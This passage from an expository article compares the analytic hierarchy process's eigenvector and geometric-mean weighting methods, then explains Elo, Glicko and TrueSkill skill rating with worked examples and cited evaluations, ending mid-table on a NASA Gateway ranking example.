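The last step combines the levels. For each option, AHP multiplies its priority on each criterion by the weight of that criterion and adds the products. The son's matrix gives the criteria weights of 0.053, 0.491, 0.238 and 0.218. (The paper prints the last as 0.213, which doesn't fit its own matrix or totals.)

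| University | Location (0.053) | Ambience (0.491) | Reputation (0.238) | Academics (0.218) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northwestern | 0.402 | 0.539 | 0.235 | 0.209 | 0.387 |
| Swarthmore | 0.115 | 0.034 | 0.521 | 0.564 | 0.270 |
| Michigan | 0.283 | 0.250 | 0.147 | 0.132 | 0.201 |
| Vanderbilt | 0.163 | 0.121 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

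Swarthmore is far ahead on reputation and academics, but ambience counts for more than those two together, so Northwestern wins. The son went there.

This calculation uses the *distributive mode*, in which the options' priorities on each criterion sum to one. The *ideal mode* divides the priorities on each criterion by the largest, so Swarthmore's 0.521 for reputation becomes 1 and Northwestern's 0.235 becomes 0.45. The choice of mode makes almost no difference here. The ideal totals, scaled to sum to one, are 0.388 for Northwestern and 0.266 for Swarthmore. The two modes can rank options differently, though, and they respond differently when somebody adds or removes an option.

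A single judgement can matter much more. Saaty's best-known example is a family choosing between three houses on eight criteria. The family said the neighbourhood was six times as important as general condition. But they also said general condition was three times as important as size, and size three times as important as neighbourhood, so their answers formed a cycle. In the 1990 paper, the consistency ratio for the criteria was 0.17. House A, which had a good neighbourhood but was in poor condition, beat house B by 0.396 to 0.341, and the family bought it.

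In 2013 Saaty used the same example to illustrate how to repair a matrix. The family's other answers implied that general condition was about twice as important as neighbourhood. Saaty reports that house B wins by 0.369 to 0.345 when that value replaces the one the family gave. The family had bought the other house, which the repaired matrix ranks second. Acting on the consistency check can therefore decide which option wins.

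### Saaty's axioms and the geometric mean method

R. W. Saaty lists four axioms for AHP:

- **Reciprocity:** if one stone is five times as heavy as another, the second is one fifth as heavy as the first.
- **Homogeneity:** the things compared are of similar magnitude. People can't usefully compare a grain of sand with an orange.
- **Dependence only on the level above:** the judge compares options with respect to the criteria, and the importance of the criteria doesn't depend on the options.
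- **Expectations:** the hierarchy includes everything that the judge thinks relevant.

These axioms concern the questions and the answers, but none determines how to turn an inconsistent matrix into weights. The eigenvector method therefore needs a separate argument.

Saaty's main argument concerns chains of comparisons. A can dominate C directly, or by dominating B, which in turn dominates C. Squaring the matrix adds up all the two-step chains, cubing it adds up the three-step chains, and so on. For each chain length, Saaty sums each option's row and scales the sums to total one. In our example, the direct judgements give 0.641, 0.238 and 0.121, and the two-step chains already give 0.649, 0.230 and 0.122. Saaty proves that the average of these scaled sums over all lengths converges to the principal eigenvector.

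The proof is sound, but the average includes chains of comparisons of infinitely many lengths, so the direct judgements make up a vanishing share of it. A reader can accept that indirect comparisons are informative and still doubt that a chain of a hundred steps deserves as much weight as a direct judgement.

The main alternative is the geometric mean method, which multiplies the n entries in an option's row, takes the nth root, and scales the results to sum to one. In our example the row products are 15, 2/3 and 1/10, with cube roots of 2.466, 0.874 and 0.464. Dividing each root by their sum gives 0.648, 0.230 and 0.122 again. The two methods always give the same weights when there are three options or the matrix is consistent. With four or more options and some inconsistency, they usually differ.

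The geometric mean method has a simple justification as a best fit. As Csató (2017) explains in *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method*, its weights minimise

Σ [ln aᵢⱼ − ln(wᵢ/wⱼ)]²,

the sum, over all pairs, of the squared differences between the logarithm of the judgement and the logarithm of the ratio of weights.

Csató also proves that two axioms single out this method. *Correctness* requires a method to return the true ratios when the matrix is consistent. The other axiom requires all the weights to stay the same when, for any three options A, B and C, we multiply the judgements of A over B, B over C and C over A by the same number. Each option then gains against one rival exactly what it loses against the other.

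The eigenvector method violates the second axiom. In Csató's example with four options, A is 8 times as good as D and every other pair is equal. Doubling the judgements round the cycle (A over B, B over D and D over A) makes A twice as good as B, B twice as good as D, and A only 4 times as good as D. The eigenvector method then lowers A's priority from 0.427 to 0.394 and breaks the tie between B and C. The geometric mean method gives A 0.393 both times and keeps B and C tied.

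This closely resembles Saari's analysis of the Borda count. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, and the geometric mean method averages these differences along each row, just as Borda adds up margins. Both ignore a balanced cycle. Risse objected that majorities in a cycle may be real facts about the voters, but that objection has less force when one judge contradicts themselves. Another objection is that two of the three answers may be accurate and the third badly wrong, in which case correcting all three equally is a mistake. Csató accepts this, but thinks equal treatment is reasonable when we know nothing more.

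Other axioms have led to the geometric mean. Csató credits the first such result to J. Fichtner, who derived it from four axioms in 1984. Two years later Fichtner replaced one of them with a condition on preserving ranks and got the eigenvector method instead. Jonathan Barzilai's later derivation of the geometric mean essentially requires each option's weight to depend only on its own row of the comparison matrix, a condition Csató is uncomfortable with.

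Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reply that the geometric mean method doesn't capture chains of dominance and can therefore produce wrong priorities. The claim about chains is too strong, because the method includes chains through one third option and leaves out only longer ones. The ratio it assigns to two options is the geometric mean of the direct judgement, counted twice, and the estimate through each third option, counted once. In our example, the direct judgement of A over B is 3 and the estimate through C is 5/2, so the ratio is the cube root of 3 × 3 × 2.5, or about 2.82.

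### Combining several judges

When several people judge the same options, AHP usually takes the geometric mean of their answers in each cell. If one judge says that A is 4 times as good as B and another says they are equal, the group's answer is 2. In the mirrored cell, 1/4 and 1 combine to 1/2, the reciprocal of 2. Ordinary averages would give 2.5 and 0.625, which aren't reciprocals. Saaty and the mathematician János Aczél proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, only the geometric mean keeps the group's matrix reciprocal.

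The group could instead calculate each judge's priorities first and then combine those. With the geometric mean method, both approaches give the same ranking, and *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (2017) derives the method's ranking from a condition on group decisions. With the eigenvector method, the two approaches can give different rankings. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) describes an example by Joaquín Pérez and Ethel Mokotoff with two judges and five options. Each judge's priorities put option 1 ahead of option 2, by 23.1 to 22.4 per cent, but the priorities from the combined matrix put option 2 ahead, by 23.1 to 22.7 per cent. The gaps are small, and the geometric mean method treats the two options as tied throughout.

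Saaty and colleagues reply that if the members agree to combine their judgements in this way, failing such a unanimity condition does not make the result less valid. This is hard to reconcile with Saaty's 2013 claim that ratio judgements and geometric means satisfy all four of Arrow's conditions, including Pareto. Saaty and colleagues themselves say that when judgements are inconsistent, unanimity holds only under restrictive conditions.

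### Do the weights keep the order of the judgements?

Bana e Costa and Vansnick's *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities* (2008) proposes a minimum standard for the weights, the *condition of order preservation*. If the judge prefers A to B and C to D, A should have a larger weight than B, and C a larger weight than D. If the judge also prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, the ratio of A's weight to B's should be larger than the ratio of C's weight to D's. The condition applies only when some set of weights can satisfy it.

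Bana e Costa and Vansnick give a numerical counterexample with four options. The eigenvector method assigns the options priorities of 0.533, 0.287, 0.139 and 0.041. The two researchers offer 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04 as an alternative.

| Pair | Judge's ratio | Eigenvector method | Alternative weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to D | 9.5 | 13 | 12 |
| B to D | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |
| C to D | 5 | 3.39 | 4 |
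| A to C | 4 | 3.83 | 3 |
| B to C | 3 | 2.06 | 2 |
| A to B | 2.5 | 1.86 | 1.5 |

The judge thinks that C's advantage over D is larger than A's advantage over C. The eigenvector weights reverse this, while the alternative weights keep all six ratios in the judge's order. The reversal comes from the indirect comparisons. The judge rates A 9.5 times as good as D but only 4 times as good as C, which suggests that C is about 2.4 times as good as D. Comparing C and D through B suggests 2.2. These indirect estimates pull the eigenvector ratio of C to D well below the judge's direct rating of 5.

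The consistency ratio for this matrix is 0.05, so Saaty's test gives the judge no reason to look again. Bana e Costa and Vansnick then go further, with five options for which no weights can preserve the order. The judge's answers include these four:

- A is 5 times as good as C.
- B is 3 times as good as D.
- C is 3 times as good as D.
- A is twice as good as B.

The first two require A/C to be larger than B/D, and the last two require C/D to be larger than A/B. Multiplying the two inequalities would make A/D larger than itself, which is impossible. Yet the consistency ratio of the full matrix is only 0.03, lower than for the matrix above, where a solution exists. The ratio measures how far the judgements as a whole are from multiplying correctly, not whether any weights can preserve their order. Even small errors in the sizes of the judgements can make that order impossible to preserve.

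Saaty and colleagues reply that the condition always holds for consistent judgements and shouldn't be expected to hold for inconsistent ones. They argue that the condition is likely to lead to wrong priorities because it uses only the original answers and leaves out the chains of comparisons. They add that more than one set of weights can satisfy it, and that imposing it changes judgements without consulting the person who made them.

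Ishizaka and Siraj also blame inconsistent answers rather than the eigenvector. In one of their matrices, the judge says that b is twice as good as a, but a gets a weight of 0.341 and b gets 0.313. The matrix has a consistency ratio of 0.07. The judge also said that a was 4 times as good as e and that b and e were equal, which together imply that a is 4 times as good as b. Given those answers, it's hard to call the method wrong for ranking a above b, much as the Thurstone model ranked Barcelona above St. Gallen.

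I don't think this answers the four-option example, where the method could have kept the judge's order but didn't. The alternative weights that keep the order fit the comparison of A with B less closely. They make A only 1.5 times as good as B, while the judge said 2.5 and the eigenvector method gives 1.86. Switching to the geometric mean method wouldn't restore the order, since it gives 3.37 for C to D and 3.89 for A to C. Bana e Costa and Vansnick say that their criticism applies to any method that doesn't build the condition in. If the order of the judge's answers matters more than their exact size, a method should include that order as a constraint.

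### Changing an answer, or the wording of the question

Under the eigenvector method, raising an option's score in one comparison can lower its rank, although a judge would expect it to do at least as well as before. Csató and Petróczy (2021), in *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method*, give an example with a matrix of six options. When the judgement of option 1 against option 2 rises from 0.3 to 0.5, option 1 falls from above option 5 to below it. This is partly because the judge rates option 5 four times as good as option 1, so credit that option 1 gains passes on to option 5. Option 1's share of the total weight also falls.

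This can't happen with the geometric mean method, because raising the judgement of option 1 against option 2 increases the product of row 1, reduces the product of row 2 and leaves the other rows unchanged.

Csató and Petróczy's matrix is very inconsistent. Option 1 is judged 8 times as good as option 3, and option 3 is judged 5 times as good as option 2, yet option 2 is at first judged more than 3 times as good as option 1. To see how common the problem is, they generated millions of random matrices and raised one judgement at a time by one step on Saaty's scale. An option lost rank in this way in 0.47 per cent of matrices with five options and 1.05 per cent of those with ten. They found no case among the 24 million possible four-option matrices on the scale, and none at any size with a consistency ratio below 0.2.

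Saaty and colleagues wrote before this result, so only their general defence of chains applies to it. In 1990, Saaty claimed that small changes in the judgements lead to "close, order preserving results". The simulations do not contradict this for judges who stay within the 0.10 limit. The danger is greater with sports results, which may contain many real cycles that nobody can correct.

Another fault does occur when the consistency ratio is within the limit. Asking how many times worse A is than B, instead of how many times better, should invert every ratio and reverse the ranking, but the eigenvector method can produce a ranking that isn't the reverse of the first. Bozóki and Csató give an example with five options and a consistency ratio of 0.082. Asking which option is better puts option 2 first, with a weight of 39.0 per cent to option 1's 36.6. Asking which is worse, and inverting the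 resulting weights, puts option 1 first, with 40.6 per cent to option 2's 36.4. The geometric mean method gives the same order either way.

Eigenvector weights can also be adjusted, in some cases, to match some judgements better without matching any other worse. In another of Bozóki and Csató's examples, a judge says that A is 2, 4 and 7 times as good as B, C and D. The eigenvector weights give ratios of 1.96, 3.63 and 6.52. Increasing A's weight by about 2 per cent changes these to 2, 3.71 and 6.66, which are all closer to the judgements, and the ratios among B, C and D stay the same. The consistency ratio is 0.074. In simulations they cite, about 10 per cent of random matrices with four to six options had this defect. The geometric mean method never has it.

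Bozóki and Csató conclude that these results are a powerful argument for the geometric mean, but add that nobody knows how often most of the faults cause trouble in practice. Saaty's reasons for preferring the eigenvector seem weaker to me because they depend on counting ever longer chains, and the asymmetry between "better" and "worse" is hard to defend when a judge means the same thing by both.

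### Tests against known quantities

Most AHP decisions have no correct answer to check the weights against, so Saaty has also tried the method on quantities that people can measure.

Saaty placed four identical chairs 9, 15, 21 and 28 yards from a light and asked judges standing by the light to compare their brightness. Saaty's children, aged five and seven, went first, followed by Saaty's wife, a mathematician who hadn't been present for the children's turn. By the inverse square law, the chairs' shares of the total brightness should be about 0.61, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06. Saaty reports that the judgements approximately followed the law. In another test, an audience of about thirty people agreed on comparisons of how much of various drinks Americans consume, and Saaty compared the resulting weights with official statistics to illustrate the method's accuracy.

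In an earlier test, a judge compared the gross national products of seven countries. Even Bana e Costa and Vansnick call the resulting priorities "remarkably close" to the real values, although they find five violations of order preservation in them. The judge had put the American economy at 4 times the size of the Soviet one, but the priorities gave a ratio of only 1.86. Since the priorities were close to the truth, the other comparisons must have corrected a large error. This supports Saaty's view that a method should sometimes overrule a direct answer. It doesn't show that the eigenvector is needed, because Bana e Costa and Vansnick's own order-preserving weights gave a ratio of 1.91.

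These tests used few judges, and the inventor of the method chose the examples. Each test involved only one criterion, so they checked how the method turns a matrix into weights but not the weighted sum. A forecast of the world chess championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Viktor Korchnoi used a full hierarchy. Ten Soviet and American grandmasters supplied the judgements by post. Saaty reports that forecasts of this kind gave the numbers of games played, drawn and won either exactly or closely enough to identify the winner. But a match has only two possible winners, so naming the right one is weak evidence that the weights were accurate.

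## How does TrueSkill infer skill from wins, losses and draws?

TrueSkill grew out of the rating system used in chess. It estimates skill from game results, which show only who won, whereas an AHP judge states how much better one option is than another.

### Elo's fixed step

Arpad Elo's system, which the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970, gives each player one number and changes it after every game:

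new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result depends on the gap between the two ratings. Elo's original version calculates it with a Thurstone model, and most current versions use a Bradley–Terry model. On the usual chess scale, a player 200 points ahead has an expected result of 0.76. If K is 24, this player gains 5.8 points for a win, and loses 6.2 for a draw and 18.2 for a loss. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

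K is the same after a player's third game as after the three-hundredth. A large K lets newcomers reach their proper level quickly, but it makes experienced players' ratings fluctuate with luck. A small K has the opposite problem. Chess organisations work around this by treating a rating as provisional for the first 20 games or so.

In the 1990s the statistician Mark Glickman proposed a better solution, Glicko, which stores both a best estimate of each player's skill and a second number, the standard deviation of a normal distribution around that estimate. The more uncertain a rating is, the more it moves after a game. The uncertainty shrinks as results come in and grows again while the player is inactive.

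Glicko only handles contests between two players. Microsoft's Xbox Live service also had team games and games where eight people played against each other, and it needed a rating for each person to arrange the next match. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel extended Glicko's idea to such games in *TrueSkill*.

### The model

TrueSkill represents uncertainty about a player's skill as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On Xbox Live, a new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.33, so the player's skill almost certainly lies between 0 and 50.

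In each game, a player's performance follows a normal distribution centred on their skill, and the player with the higher performance wins. This is Thurstone's model, with performances in place of impressions. The standard deviation of performance, β, is 25/6 (about 4.17) for every player. A player whose skill is β higher than an opponent's wins 76 per cent of the games between them.

A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. Two teams draw if their performances are within a margin ε of each other. Whoever runs the system sets ε from the share of games that end in draws. For two equally skilled players, the chance of a draw is 2Φ(ε/(√2β)) − 1, so ε is about 0.74 if one game in ten is a draw.

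Finally, TrueSkill assumes that skill changes over time. Before each game, it adds τ² to the player's variance σ², where τ is about 0.083. Winn explains in *Allowing the skills to vary* that an early version didn't do this, and some players' ratings got stuck at low values even as the players improved. Their σ had become so small that new results hardly changed μ.

With drift, σ never shrinks to zero. If a player always meets opponents with the same μ and σ as their own, and there are no draws, σ levels off at about 0.79. A win then adds about 0.08 to μ, compared with 4.2 for a newcomer who beats another newcomer.

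### From a result to a new belief

Suppose two newcomers, A and B, play a game and A wins. Under Bayes' rule, the old probability of each possible value of A's skill is multiplied by the chance that a player with that skill would have won. A player with skill 35 would beat an unknown newcomer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a player with skill 15. The two values were equally plausible before the game, but 35 is now about five times as plausible as 15.

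The new distribution is lopsided, because the win has removed much of the lower half and left the top almost unchanged. Winn points out in *A solution* that describing this distribution exactly takes four numbers instead of two, and that more games would complicate it further. TrueSkill therefore replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, and uses this as the starting belief for A's next game.

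To find the mean and variance, TrueSkill uses a factor graph. This is a diagram with a node for every unknown quantity and a node for every assumption that connects them. In a two-player game, it links the two skills to the two performances, the performances to the difference between them, and the difference to the result. The calculation goes down the graph and back up:

1. A's skill has a variance of 69.4 and the noise in performance adds 17.4, so A's performance has a variance of 86.8. The same is true of B. The difference between their performances has a mean of 0 and a variance of 173.6, which is a standard deviation of 13.2.
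2. Since A won, the difference must have been positive. Cutting off the negative half leaves a distribution with a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 7.9. TrueSkill replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation.
3. Uncertainty about A's skill makes up 69.4 of the 173.6, or 40 per cent. A's mean therefore rises by 40 per cent of 10.5, which is 4.2 points, and B's falls by the same amount.

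For a single game between two players, TrueSkill computes the exact mean and variance of each player's skill and approximates only the shape of the distribution. But it then stores the two players' skill estimates separately. If A beats B and B later turns out to be very strong, A's win should count for more, but TrueSkill can't go back and revise its estimate of A.

With three or more teams, TrueSkill compares each team with the next one in the final order. These comparisons affect each other, so the algorithm repeats them until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation propagation. Herbrich and colleagues found that TrueSkill never took more than twice as long as Elo's update.

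In an example from Microsoft Research, eight newcomers play one game, after which their means, from first place to last, are 36.8, 32.2, 29.1, 26.3, 23.7, 20.9, 17.8 and 13.2. A Borda count would space the eight places equally, but TrueSkill puts 4.5 points between first and second and only 2.6 between fourth and fifth, because normally distributed performances cluster in the middle. The two middle players also have the smallest σ, 4.87 against 5.75 for the first and last, because the result limits the estimate of their skill from both sides.

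### The two-player formulas

For two players and no draws, the whole calculation reduces to a few formulas, which Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, in *TrueSkill Through Time*, set out. W is the winner and L is the loser:

c² = 2β² + σ_W² + σ_L²

t = (μ_W − μ_L)/c

v = φ(t)/Φ(t) and w = v(v + t)

new μ_W = μ_W + (σ_W²/c) v

new μ_L = μ_L − (σ_L²/c) v

new σ² = σ² (1 − (σ²/c²) w), for each player.

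Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The number v measures how surprising the result is. It is close to zero when a strong favourite wins and large when an outsider wins.

For A and B, c is 13.2, t is 0, v is 0.798 and w is 0.637. A's mean rises by (69.4/13.2) × 0.798 = 4.2, and each variance falls from 69.4 to 51.8. The table shows this result and three possible results of a game between a newcomer and an established player with μ = 30 and σ = 1. Each cell gives μ, with σ in brackets. The calculations leave out drift, and the last row assumes that one in ten games between equals is a draw.

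| Result | Newcomer afterwards | Opponent afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomer beats another newcomer | 29.2 (7.19) | 20.8 (7.19) |
| Newcomer beats the established player | 32.7 (6.00) | 29.89 (1.00) |
| Newcomer loses to the established player | 21.5 (6.76) | 30.05 (1.00) |
| Newcomer draws with the established player | 28.3 (4.87) | 29.95 (1.00) |

When the newcomer beats the established player, the newcomer gains 7.7 points and the established player loses only 0.11. Elo would change both ratings by the same amount, which TrueSkill does only when the two players have the same σ.

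TrueSkill gives the newcomer a 31 per cent chance of winning this game. A win would add 7.7 points to their μ and a loss would subtract 3.5. Weighted by their chances, the gain and the loss are equal, so if the forecast is right, nobody can expect to raise their μ just by playing.

A draw reduces the newcomer's σ more than a win or a loss does, because it shows that the two performances were almost the same rather than only which one was higher.

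### Leaderboards and matchmaking

TrueSkill ranks players on a leaderboard by μ − 3σ, a deliberately cautious estimate of skill. If the normal distribution is right, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that a player's skill is higher than this. A newcomer starts at 25 − 3 × 8.33 ≈ 0.

Ranking by μ − 3σ can give a different order from ranking by μ. After beating the established player, the newcomer has a higher mean, 32.7 against 29.9, but a lower displayed rating, 14.7 against 26.9. The newcomer has to keep playing to bring σ down and climb the leaderboard.

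A win can lower the displayed rating. Suppose a player with μ = 40 and σ = 1 beats one with μ = 20 and σ = 1. The win was almost certain, so μ hardly changes, but the drift before the game has increased σ slightly, and the winner's displayed rating falls by about 0.01. Microsoft Research gives this explanation to a player who won a four-person race against lower-ranked opponents and dropped about 50 places.

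For matchmaking, TrueSkill uses the chance that two players would draw, relative to the highest possible chance, as the margin ε shrinks to zero:

quality = √(2β²/c²) × exp(−(μ_A − μ_B)²/(2c²)).

This works even for games that can't end in a draw. Two established players with the same μ and a σ of 1 have a match quality of 0.97, but two newcomers, who also share the same μ, have a match quality of only 0.45 because their real skills could be far apart. A newcomer is better matched with an established player whose μ is 25 (0.57), or even 30 (0.51). Close matches are more fun, and because their results are hard to predict, they also give TrueSkill the most information about the players' skills.

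### Does it predict better than Elo?

Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill in 2006 on thousands of games from the public trial of Halo 2, an Xbox shooting game. Elo wasn't designed for teams, so to use it they compared each player with every other player and averaged the updates. They counted how often TrueSkill and Elo each predicted the wrong order.

The two systems also competed directly. Each picked the 20 per cent of games that it rated as most evenly matched, and the other had to predict the results.

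| Type of game | TrueSkill, all games | Elo, all games | TrueSkill, on Elo's picks | Elo, on TrueSkill's picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head to head | 32.44% | 33.24% | 30.83% | 40.57% |
| Eight players, each alone | 30.82% | 32.14% | 35.64% | 38.30% |
| Four against four | 35.23% | 34.92% | 37.17% | 42.55% |
| Eight against eight | 38.15% | 39.49% | 29.94% | 44.12% |

Over all games, the two systems' error rates were close, and TrueSkill's was slightly higher in games of four against four. The difference was much larger in the contest. TrueSkill had a lower error rate on the head-to-head games that Elo picked as even than on head-to-head games in general, which means that many of those games were not evenly matched. For a service that arranges even matches, this matters more than the overall error rate.

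Herbrich and colleagues also checked whether the games each system rated as most even were the ones that ended in draws. TrueSkill did better than Elo at this in the head-to-head and eight-player games but worse in the small-team games. They suggest it did worse there because most of the small-team games were Capture the Flag, where a team's performance may not be the sum of its members' performances. This could also explain the small-team prediction errors, although they don't say so.

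Later tests also found that TrueSkill's overall advantage is small. In *EsportsBench*, Thorrez tuned eleven rating systems on results from 20 competitive video games and tested them on the year to March 2024. On average, Glicko-2 (a later version of Glicko) predicted 65.99 per cent of winners correctly, Glicko 65.97, TrueSkill 65.85 and Elo 65.09. Glicko may have had an advantage because it processed each week's matches together, while the others processed them one at a time.

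*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) compares rating systems on eight data sets, including one in which people choose between the answers of two language models. The measure is log loss, which penalises confident wrong forecasts. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50–50 scores 0.693. The last column shows a version of Elo that gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles.

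| Data | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Elo with several numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renju (a board game) | 50 | 0.604 | 0.610 | 0.600 | 0.611 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.635 | 0.631 | 0.639 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.637 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.676 | 0.679 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.569 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.637 |
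| Language models | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Hearthstone card decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.685 |

TrueSkill had the lowest loss on four of the eight but was clearly worse than Elo on StarCraft. These results don't show that either TrueSkill or Glicko is better in general. All the contests in both studies had two sides, so neither study tested TrueSkill's main advantage, rating individuals from games with many players or teams.

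### Is one number enough?

TrueSkill gives each player a single skill, so like the Bradley–Terry model it can't represent a cycle in which each of three playing styles tends to beat the next. Tang, Wang and Jin tested the Bradley–Terry model with fixed skills and rejected it on all eight of their data sets. This doesn't directly refute TrueSkill, which lets skill drift and uses a different win-probability curve, but real games are clearly too complicated to describe with one fixed number per player.

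A simple system with one number per player still had the lowest prediction loss on every data set except Hearthstone. Tang, Wang and Jin attribute this to limited data. A richer model can fit the truth more closely, but it needs more games to learn from, and most players don't play enough. The researchers also tried forecasting each pair's results from that pair's past games alone, which is the kind of separation that IIA requires. This method had the highest loss on five of the six data sets where they tested it.

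Landfried and Mocskos (2025), in *TrueSkill Through Time*, tested whether tennis players have extra skill on particular surfaces by treating each player as a team of a general player and a specialist on the surface, such as clay or grass. Across all players, the model without specialists fitted the data best. But for Rafael Nadal's matches alone, adding specialists improved the fit, and his estimated skill was 1.05β higher on clay than on grass. That gap means Nadal on clay would beat Nadal on grass about 77 per cent of the time.

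The normal distribution is another simplification. It makes v keep growing as a result becomes more surprising, so one freak result can move an uncertain rating a long way. In Elo's formula, one game can never move a rating by more than K. Ebtekar and Liu, in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021), suggested that other distributions might limit the influence of freak results, but knew of no version of TrueSkill that used one.

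### Teams and draws

TrueSkill treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, so if two friends only ever play on the same team, the results don't show which of them is better. TrueSkill divides each gain or loss between them in proportion to their variances. If friends play better together than apart, their ratings end up too high for games with strangers and too low for games with each other.

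TrueSkill also ignores the score, so winning by one point counts the same as winning by a hundred. *Score-based Bayesian Skill Learning* extends the model with separate skills for attack and defence, and reports more accurate forecasts of who will win.

TrueSkill treats a draw as evidence that two players are close in skill, and it assumes that equally matched beginners draw as often as equally matched experts. This assumption can fail too. Microsoft Research notes that professional chess players draw more often than beginners.

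Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested what a draw means on three sets of comparisons between language models, in which 30 to 40 per cent of results were draws. They ran four rating systems as usual, then again with ratings left unchanged after draws. Ignoring draws in this way gave a relative improvement in accuracy of 3.0 per cent for Elo and 0.5 per cent for TrueSkill, even though the systems still had to predict the draws. Models with close ratings drew almost no more often than others. But draws were 37 per cent more likely on questions rated as very easy, where a draw may show only that both models could answer the question.

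People who use TrueSkill outside games often have to decide what counts as a draw. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, tried two rules for scoring language models on test questions. The first counted a draw if two models' success rates on a question differed by less than 0.05. The second marked each model as passing or failing and counted a draw if both passed or both failed. The first rule separated the models more clearly because it used more of the information in the scores. TrueSkill can also work from rankings, as in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026), which uses it to rate instructions for a language model.

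### TrueSkill Through Time

TrueSkill uses each game once, in order, and then discards it, so the order of games can affect the ratings. Landfried and Mocskos give an example with three games: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each player has one win and one loss, so all three should have the same rating. With Xbox Live's starting values and no drift or draws, TrueSkill gives final means of 22.9 for A, 25.0 for B and 25.1 for C. A is rated lowest because A lost the final game, to an opponent whose rating was low at the time.

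Dangauthier and colleagues fixed this in 2007 with TrueSkill Through Time, which goes through the games repeatedly, forwards and backwards, until the ratings stop changing. Before it uses a game again, it removes that game's earlier effect, so no result counts twice. If A beats B and B later proves to be very strong, A's earlier rating goes up. In the three-game cycle, all three players get the same mean and their uncertainty falls. A's σ, for example, goes from 3.8 to 2.4 on Landfried and Mocskos's scale.

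Dangauthier and colleagues applied TrueSkill Through Time to 3.5 million chess games played by about 206,000 people between 1850 and 2006. The computation took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. They scored each model by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual results, so a score closer to zero is better. They reported −3.95 million for TrueSkill Through Time and −4.23 million for a naive model that always gives a draw a 30.3 per cent chance and divides the rest equally between the players.

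This comparison is weaker than it looks because the naive forecast, calculated directly, should score about −3.84 million, which is better than TrueSkill Through Time. In a footnote, the paper attributes the naive model's reported score to "leakage due to approximate inference". The paper doesn't report a score for ordinary TrueSkill, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra passes improved the fit.

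Another version gave each player a personal draw margin, to allow for some players being harder to beat. It scored −3.66 million, which is better than the naive forecast on either calculation. This is good evidence that a single draw margin for everyone is a poor assumption in chess.

The method's main use is to study the past. In *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, Duffield, Power and Rimella used the same idea with a different model to estimate the skill of the football club Tottenham from 2011 to 2023. The estimates that also used later matches changed more smoothly than the running ones and showed a gentler decline at the end of Mauricio Pochettino's time as manager.

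Comparing players from different eras is riskier. Dangauthier and colleagues conclude that chess players have become stronger over 150 years, but they discuss an objection from Rod Edwards, who built an earlier set of historical chess ratings. If two equal players learn the same new idea at the same time and only play each other, their results won't show that either has improved. Dangauthier and colleagues reply that new ideas spread unevenly among many players, so some of the improvement should be visible. This is plausible, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

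Players must be matched before their future results are known, and Winn says recalculating every rating after each new game would be far too slow for a service with millions of games a day. Xbox Live therefore needed a different way to learn more about players' skill from each game.

### TrueSkill 2

*TrueSkill 2* (Minka, Cleven and Zaykov, 2018) added more information about each player to Microsoft's original model: their experience, whether they joined as part of a group, how many opponents they killed, how often they quit, and their skill in other types of game. TrueSkill 2 correctly predicted 68 per cent of results in past Halo 5 matches, compared with 52 per cent for the original TrueSkill.

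Random guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. TrueSkill's figure is low partly because the matchmaking service arranges even matches, which are hard to predict. But TrueSkill 2 predicted the same matches much better, so they can't all have been even. Its gain of 16 percentage points is far larger than the differences in overall accuracy between Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill in the tests above, which suggests that for online shooters the extra information matters more than the choice between those three.

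The extra information also makes the system less general, because not every game has kills or squads. Microsoft had earlier refused to count individual statistics in team games because it thought players would chase them at their team's expense. TrueSkill 2 first appeared in Gears of War 4, and Microsoft later used it in Halo 5, Gears 5, Halo Infinite and Forza Motorsport.

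## Do the methods agree when given the same comparisons?

When comparisons are the only evidence, the methods can rank the same options differently, as some data from NASA show.

Astronauts tested designs for the living quarters of Gateway, a space station that NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon. They compared pairs from a list of 20 capabilities, such as a second galley or a way to get rid of trash, and for each pair agreed on which was more important or called it a tie. NASA then ranked the capabilities with AHP, coding "more important" as 2, "less important" as 1/2 and a tie as 1. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) analyses the first six capabilities on the list. Each row below shows how one of these six did against the other five.

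| | Toilet | Galley | Table | Removal | Storage | Interface | Wins minus losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra toilet | – | win | win | tie | win | tie | +3 |
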